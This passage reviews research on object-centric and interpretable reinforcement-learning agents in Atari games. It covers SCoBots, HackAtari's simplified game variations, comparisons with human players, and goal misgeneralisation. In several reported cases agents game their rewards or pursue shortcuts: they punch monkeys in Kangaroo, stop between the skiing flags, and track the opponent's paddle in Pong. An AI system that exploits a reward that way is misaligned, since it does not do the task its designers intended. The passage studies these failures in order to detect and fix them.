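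Skiing has a different problem, known as credit assignment. An agent can hardly tell which of its many moves earned the final reward, because the game subtracts a little at every step to discourage slow runs and gives the reward for passing gates only at the end. Delfosse and his colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, which shows that people can introduce a side-goal of their own when they try to correct an agent. After the researchers added a reward for speed, guided SCoBots reached −6,530 points, or 83% on the human-normalised scale, while unguided and deep agents did worse than random play.

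Language models can write such rewards too. *OCALM* (2024), by Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, lists Delfosse as one of four equal contributors. Its method gives a language model a description of the game and its types of objects. The model writes functions for useful relations, such as whether two objects have collided, and then a reward function in Python. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, the reward function gave 1 for reaching the top, −1 for hitting a car and a small bonus for progress.

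Pixel-based agents trained on these rewards for 10 million frames in each of three runs, without access to the game's score. They were competitive with normally trained agents in Freeway and Seaquest but not in Pong. When the researchers skipped the step about relations, the reward function for Freeway failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent learned nothing useful. A person can find such a mistake by reading the code.

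### A wrong goal or a wrong cue?

Delfosse and colleagues compare Pong with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

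By their definition, goal misgeneralisation requires more than a low score in the new situation. The agent must also still act capably and appear to optimise a different reward. Formally, its behaviour τ must satisfy

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average, where p_agt is the probability of that behaviour for an agent that pursues some goal and p_dev is its probability for a policy without one. If an agent simply stops doing anything sensible, they call it a failure of capability.

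Pong does not clearly meet this standard. The agents scored no better than random play in NoEnemy, and no one has shown that they were competently doing something else. One possible side-goal is staying level with the opponent, which could be tested in LazyEnemy by checking whether the agent lines up with the stationary paddle, but the paper does not report this measurement. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what stronger evidence might look like. They had maze agents choose between pairs of unfamiliar objects, scored each object using some of the choices, and correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. There is no comparable evidence of a consistent goal in Pong. The simplest reading is that the agents were trying to return the ball and used the wrong cue to locate it.

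*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes cases in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the specification is correct. In Kangaroo, however, the agents already neglected the joey during training. If punching earns more reward than reaching the joey, they were doing what the reward encouraged, and the specification is at fault. Delfosse and colleagues call this an "ill-defined reward" and distinguish it from the misalignment in Pong.

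In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. This suggests that another remedy for Pong could be to vary the opponent's movements during training. That would work without a readable policy, but someone has to know what to vary, which the tree revealed in Pong.

### Learning the objects from pixels

The SCoBots results depend on almost perfect object data and on concepts that people selected for each game. In Kangaroo, for instance, guided agents used only the two closest objects of each type. The authors provided the guidance themselves, so the experiments do not show how well an outside expert's guidance would work.

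Grandien and colleagues addressed the first problem by building SCoBots that start from pixels. They detected objects with SPACE, using the motion and continuity training from Delfosse's earlier project, then sorted the objects into types without labels and tracked them between frames. As before, a network learned to act on the relations, but a program then converted it into if-then rules instead of a tree. For each game, the table shows average scores for the set-up in which the complete system did best. The maximum is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

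| Source of objects | Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCAtari | Neural network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| OCAtari | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned detector | Neural network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned detector | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the complete system scored nearly as high as the version using OCAtari's objects, but this was the best of four set-ups, and the other three had negative scores. In Boxing, most of the loss came from the detector. In Skiing, the detector mistook many trees for the player, and the researchers did not train an agent for that game. They note that errors can accumulate from one step to the next.

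The rules were also hard to read because there were many of them, their conditions were long, and several rules with different actions could apply at once. A shortcut like the one in Pong would be much harder to spot in such a policy than in a tree with a condition on the opponent's paddle.

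## Testing agents on easier versions of their games, 2024 to 2026

If agents could win at Pong by watching the wrong paddle, they might rely on similar shortcuts in other games. To test this, Delfosse and Jannis Blüml built HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presented 50 variations of 16 games. By May 2025, the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

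### How HackAtari alters a game

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the researchers cannot rewrite the rules. Instead, they change values in the console's memory while the game runs, using what they learned about the memory when they built OCAtari. Some changes apply at every step and others only when a game starts. HackAtari can also replace the reward without changing the memory.

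In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. The researchers stop the cars as follows:

1. They identify the memory cells that belong to the cars. Cells 77 to 86 hold the colours, and cells 33 to 43 control the movement.
2. They write new values into these cells. Zeros in the colour cells turn every car black, and the same number in all the movement cells makes the cars drive side by side.
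3. To stop the traffic, HackAtari keeps overwriting the relevant values, so the game never gets to move a car. It also shifts some cars to preset positions.

The chicken, the controls and the scoring stay the same, but crossing the road is now trivial.

The right cell to change is not always obvious. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50, but only cell 21 controls the paddle. Changing cell 50 has no effect, and the game replaces the new value at the next step.

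### Why an easier game is a better test

An agent that does badly on a harder game may fail only because the game is harder, as a person might. Blüml and colleagues rule out this explanation by testing agents on "simplifications", changes to a game that do not lower people's scores.

When an agent fails on an easier version of its game, added difficulty can't be the reason, but the agent may be failing because it has never seen the change before. This could explain failures with stationary cars as well as with the hidden paddle in Pong. Further work, such as reading the agent's decision tree, is needed to find out what it learned.

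The 2024 paper already included a small comparison with people, at least three per game. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, people's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200, while PPO agents' average fell from 1,838 to zero. But PPO agents trained on this easier version from the start also scored zero, and the same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels. With no monkeys to punch, an agent gets few early rewards and may never find the joey by chance. The zero in Kangaroo is therefore weak evidence that the agents relied on a misleading cue.

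In Pong, by contrast, agents trained against the lazy opponent, which stands still after returning the ball, scored 18.1 in this version, while agents trained on the normal game scored −12.6 in it. The altered game can therefore be learned, but what agents learn in the normal game does not transfer to it.

### The comparison with people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (May 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale. Delfosse and Blüml contributed equally to this preprint, which the group presented at two workshops that year.

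Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that play from pixels: DQN, three of its variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once. They also tested several object-centric agents, including SCoBots, which have concept bottlenecks. Most agents trained for 200 million frames on the original game, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second, and none trained on the variations. The appendix lists 17 games and 32 variations, although the main text gives 30 variations at one point.

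For the human study, the researchers recruited paid participants online and used 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practiced a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. The appendix supports the lower figure. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had skipped a phase, stopped playing or reported technical problems.

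The paper measures the change in performance as

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the scores of the player and of random play on the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores on the variation. In Freeway, people went from 17.7 to 35.8 points. Random play scored 0 and then about 0.5, so their change was (35.3 − 17.7)/17.7, or about +99%. PPO went from 31 to 7.6, a change of about −77%.

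The table shows average scores on the original and on the variation for ten of the games.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
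| Asterix, player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

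People improved on 13 of the 15 games and did worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents lost much of their score on most games. IMPALA held up best among the pixel agents but still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. One of these appears to be Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scores 90 when only the top two pins are in play.

IMPALA nevertheless stayed above the human reference on average because it had started far above it. In Breakout, it lost three-quarters of its points and still had more than twice the human reference score of 30.5.

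SCoBots lost the least, with a drop that the paper reports as 20%. The poster by Blüml and colleagues gives the drop as −0.2, compared with −0.5 for IMPALA and −1.0 to −1.4 for the other pixel agents. These look like differences in human-normalised score, so SCoBots probably lost 20 percentage points of the human reference rather than a fifth of their own score. They also started from a lower level in some games. In Freeway, SCoBots responded as people did, and their score rose from 30 to 41, while an ordinary neural network that received a list of objects fell from 31 to zero.

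### How much the comparison shows

The agents' failures are too large and too frequent to be noise, but the evidence on humans is weaker. Everyone played the variation last, after about half an hour with the original, and no control group played the original again, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In Pong, Breakout and Boxing, the gains were small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Practice is less likely to explain the fivefold increases in Kangaroo and River Raid.

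Not every variation was simply an easier version of the same task. The altered River Raid limits when the player can shoot and awards points for dodging, which an agent trained to shoot has had no chance to learn. Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man do not meet the paper's definition of a simplification, since people scored lower on the altered versions of both. Blüml and colleagues suggest that fatigue or overly specific strategies may explain the Ms. Pac-Man result, but they still count all 15 variations as simplifications.

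People also had help that the agents did not. The sample instruction page for Freeway explains the goal, the scoring and the controls, and states that all cars are stopped. Even without instructions, an adult knows what a road is and that a stopped car will not hit anyone. The agents practiced for weeks and people only briefly, but the agents started with no such knowledge and had only the screen and the score to learn from.

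### The authors' views

The paper's claim is narrower than its title, because a footnote defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications of tasks that involve relations between objects. RL researchers usually train and test agents on the same game, whereas other areas of machine learning keep separate test data. Blüml and colleagues argue that testing on held-out variations should become standard in RL too, including in benchmarks more complex than Atari. Their results strongly support this proposal, since scores on the original games did not reveal the failures.

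The authors also argue that agents need some of the assumptions people bring to a task: the world consists of objects, some events cause others, large tasks break down into smaller ones, and other players have goals. People's advantage from prior knowledge makes the comparison with agents less fair, but it is consistent with this argument. The evidence from the agents is mixed. Object-centric agents coped well with changes of colour, but most still failed when the gameplay changed. IMPALA, which has no built-in notion of objects, did better than many of them. The authors suggest that how it collects and corrects experience may explain this, but they did not test this explanation.

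Their third conclusion responds to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, which proposed that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence. Blüml and colleagues reply that "reward alone is not enough" without the right assumptions and tests. Their experiments support this for agents trained on one fixed game, but do not show that reward would fall short for agents trained on many variations. The agents that learned to beat the lazy opponent in Pong suggest that more varied training could help.

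Delfosse and his co-authors acknowledge that Atari games are highly stylised, that results may not carry over to realistic settings, and that the variations have no common scale of difficulty. They also warn that developers could tune agents to HackAtari's particular changes as it becomes popular. They expect that an agent that trains only on the original game and then solves enough variations is probably pursuing the intended goal, but this test only works if the variations remain unseen.

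### Hiding everything except the objects

One proposed remedy keeps the ordinary neural network but changes the image it receives. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, including Delfosse, locate the objects on the screen, draw a box around each and black out everything outside the boxes. The simplest version leaves the objects as they look in the game. Other versions fill every box with white, give each type of object its own shade, or put each type in a separate image.

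All agents won normal Pong 21–0. Against the lazy opponent, the agent that saw the full image fell to −4.4, while the agent that saw only the objects scored 20. The other three versions averaged between 8 and 12, with large differences between runs. An agent that received a list of coordinates lost every point, scoring −21.

According to the masking paper, this result contradicts the group's earlier claim, in the SCoBots paper, that fixing the Pong problem requires turning the screen into symbols. The masking paper suggests that the network favours features that are close together, so with the background gone, the ball, which bounces off the agent's own paddle, becomes an easier cue than the distant opponent. Nearness is not built into a list of numbers in this way.

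Masking helped much less in other games. In the human comparison, agents with either of the two simplest masks scored zero in Freeway with stopped cars, worse than ordinary PPO. The masks can also remove important information, such as the river in River Raid. When the researchers straightened the river, the score of the agent with the full picture fell from 7,849 to 6,689. The masked agents fell from about 8,000 to below 3,000, probably because they had memorised the river's original course without being able to see it.

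### Recovering the rules of the game

COMET, the program that Dillies and colleagues built to reconstruct a game's rules from its memory, is meant to give an agent information that masking does not provide about which object causes another to move. Delfosse is joint first author of the paper.

COMET records a game and detects the objects in each frame. It then uses symbolic regression, a search for simple formulas that fit the data, to link what is on the screen to the memory. For the ball in Pong, it might find that

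height = s₁ − 14,

where s₁ is the value of one memory cell. Next, it searches for the formula that updates this cell, such as

new s₁ = s₁ + s₂.

Because s₂ is new, COMET also searches for its update rule, and continues until no cells are unexplained. Finally, a language model labels the variables. In this example, it labels s₂ as the ball's vertical speed.

The researchers applied COMET to Pong and Freeway, using about 8,000 steps of human play. In Freeway, COMET correctly found that some cars move at every step while others wait for a counter to run down. But its formula also used an irrelevant cell, which stayed at −1 throughout play, in place of a constant. This formula and the false rule for the opponent in Pong both fit the recordings, so the researchers plan to have COMET change values itself and observe the results.

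COMET has not yet been shown to stop agents from relying on shortcuts, because the paper trains no agent on the recovered rules. It also needs access to a game's internal memory, though the paper notes that many agents do at least part of their training in simulators, where such access is possible.

### Learning from logic, then playing without it

*Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, March 2026) addresses agents that settle for easy points. Delfosse is sixth of its eight authors. The researchers use HackAtari to separately train "options", which are small policies for one part of a task, such as climbing. Logical rules then choose among the options while a neural network learns alongside, and the agent mixes the two policies as BlendRL does.

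After this stage, the researchers discard the rules and the options, and the network keeps training on the game alone. The finished agent does not need a list of objects or logical reasoning to play.

In Kangaroo, ordinary PPO, DQN and C51 agents never reached the second floor, while all agents with the logical pretraining did. The DQN and C51 versions reached the top floor every time, and the PPO version, with its rules still in place, did so half the time. Giving PPO the object data without the logical pretraining did not help it reach the third floor, so the pretraining mattered more than the object data.

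Scores at this stage were misleading. The pretrained PPO network averaged 2,754 points in Kangaroo, while an ordinary PPO agent that stayed in a corner and punched monkeys averaged 14,592. After further training without the rules, the pretrained network reached 131,842. This is further evidence that agents end up punching monkeys because the rescue is hard to discover. However, as in the BlendRL experiments, the first level repeated in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, which makes very high totals possible.

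In Donkey Kong, the final agent averaged 216,793 (standard deviation 125,655), while ordinary PPO scored 4,536. Pretraining brought no clear gain in Seaquest, which the authors think may be due to poorly chosen rules or options. People still have to supply both, so the method moves the need for human knowledge to the training phase rather than removing it.

### Describing objects relative to the player

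Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues build on OCAtari and HackAtari in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper from the lab on which Delfosse is not an author. They cite a 2026 journal paper on object channels that he co-wrote, and they question the usual practice of giving agents each object's position on the screen. An agent given these positions that learns to reach for a cauldron five pixels to its right has to learn the same response again for other parts of the screen.

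Their solution is to choose one object as an anchor, usually the player, and subtract its position from all the others:

relative position = p_object − p_anchor.

They do the same for velocities. If the whole scene shifts, both positions change by the same amount and the difference stays the same.

On 13 Atari games, this change raised the average human-normalised score of a transformer, a type of network well suited to sets of objects, from 0.54 to 1.10. An agent that played from pixels scored 0.69. On HackAtari variations, the transformer's performance fell by 4% with relative positions and by 30% with absolute ones.

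The pixel agent lost only 7% on these variations, so the advantage over it in robustness was small. Pixel agents lost far more in the 2025 study, but that study used a different selection of variations and a different measure, and the size of a drop depends heavily on such choices when there is no common scale of difficulty. The benefit was clearest when the researchers only shifted the picture. The pixel agent then lost 88%, while the transformer with relative positions was almost unaffected.

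The agent's performance depends heavily on the choice of anchor. In a simple game of tag, it made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor, but only 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object. A person must currently choose the anchor for each game, and the experiments assume that the agent detects every object perfectly.
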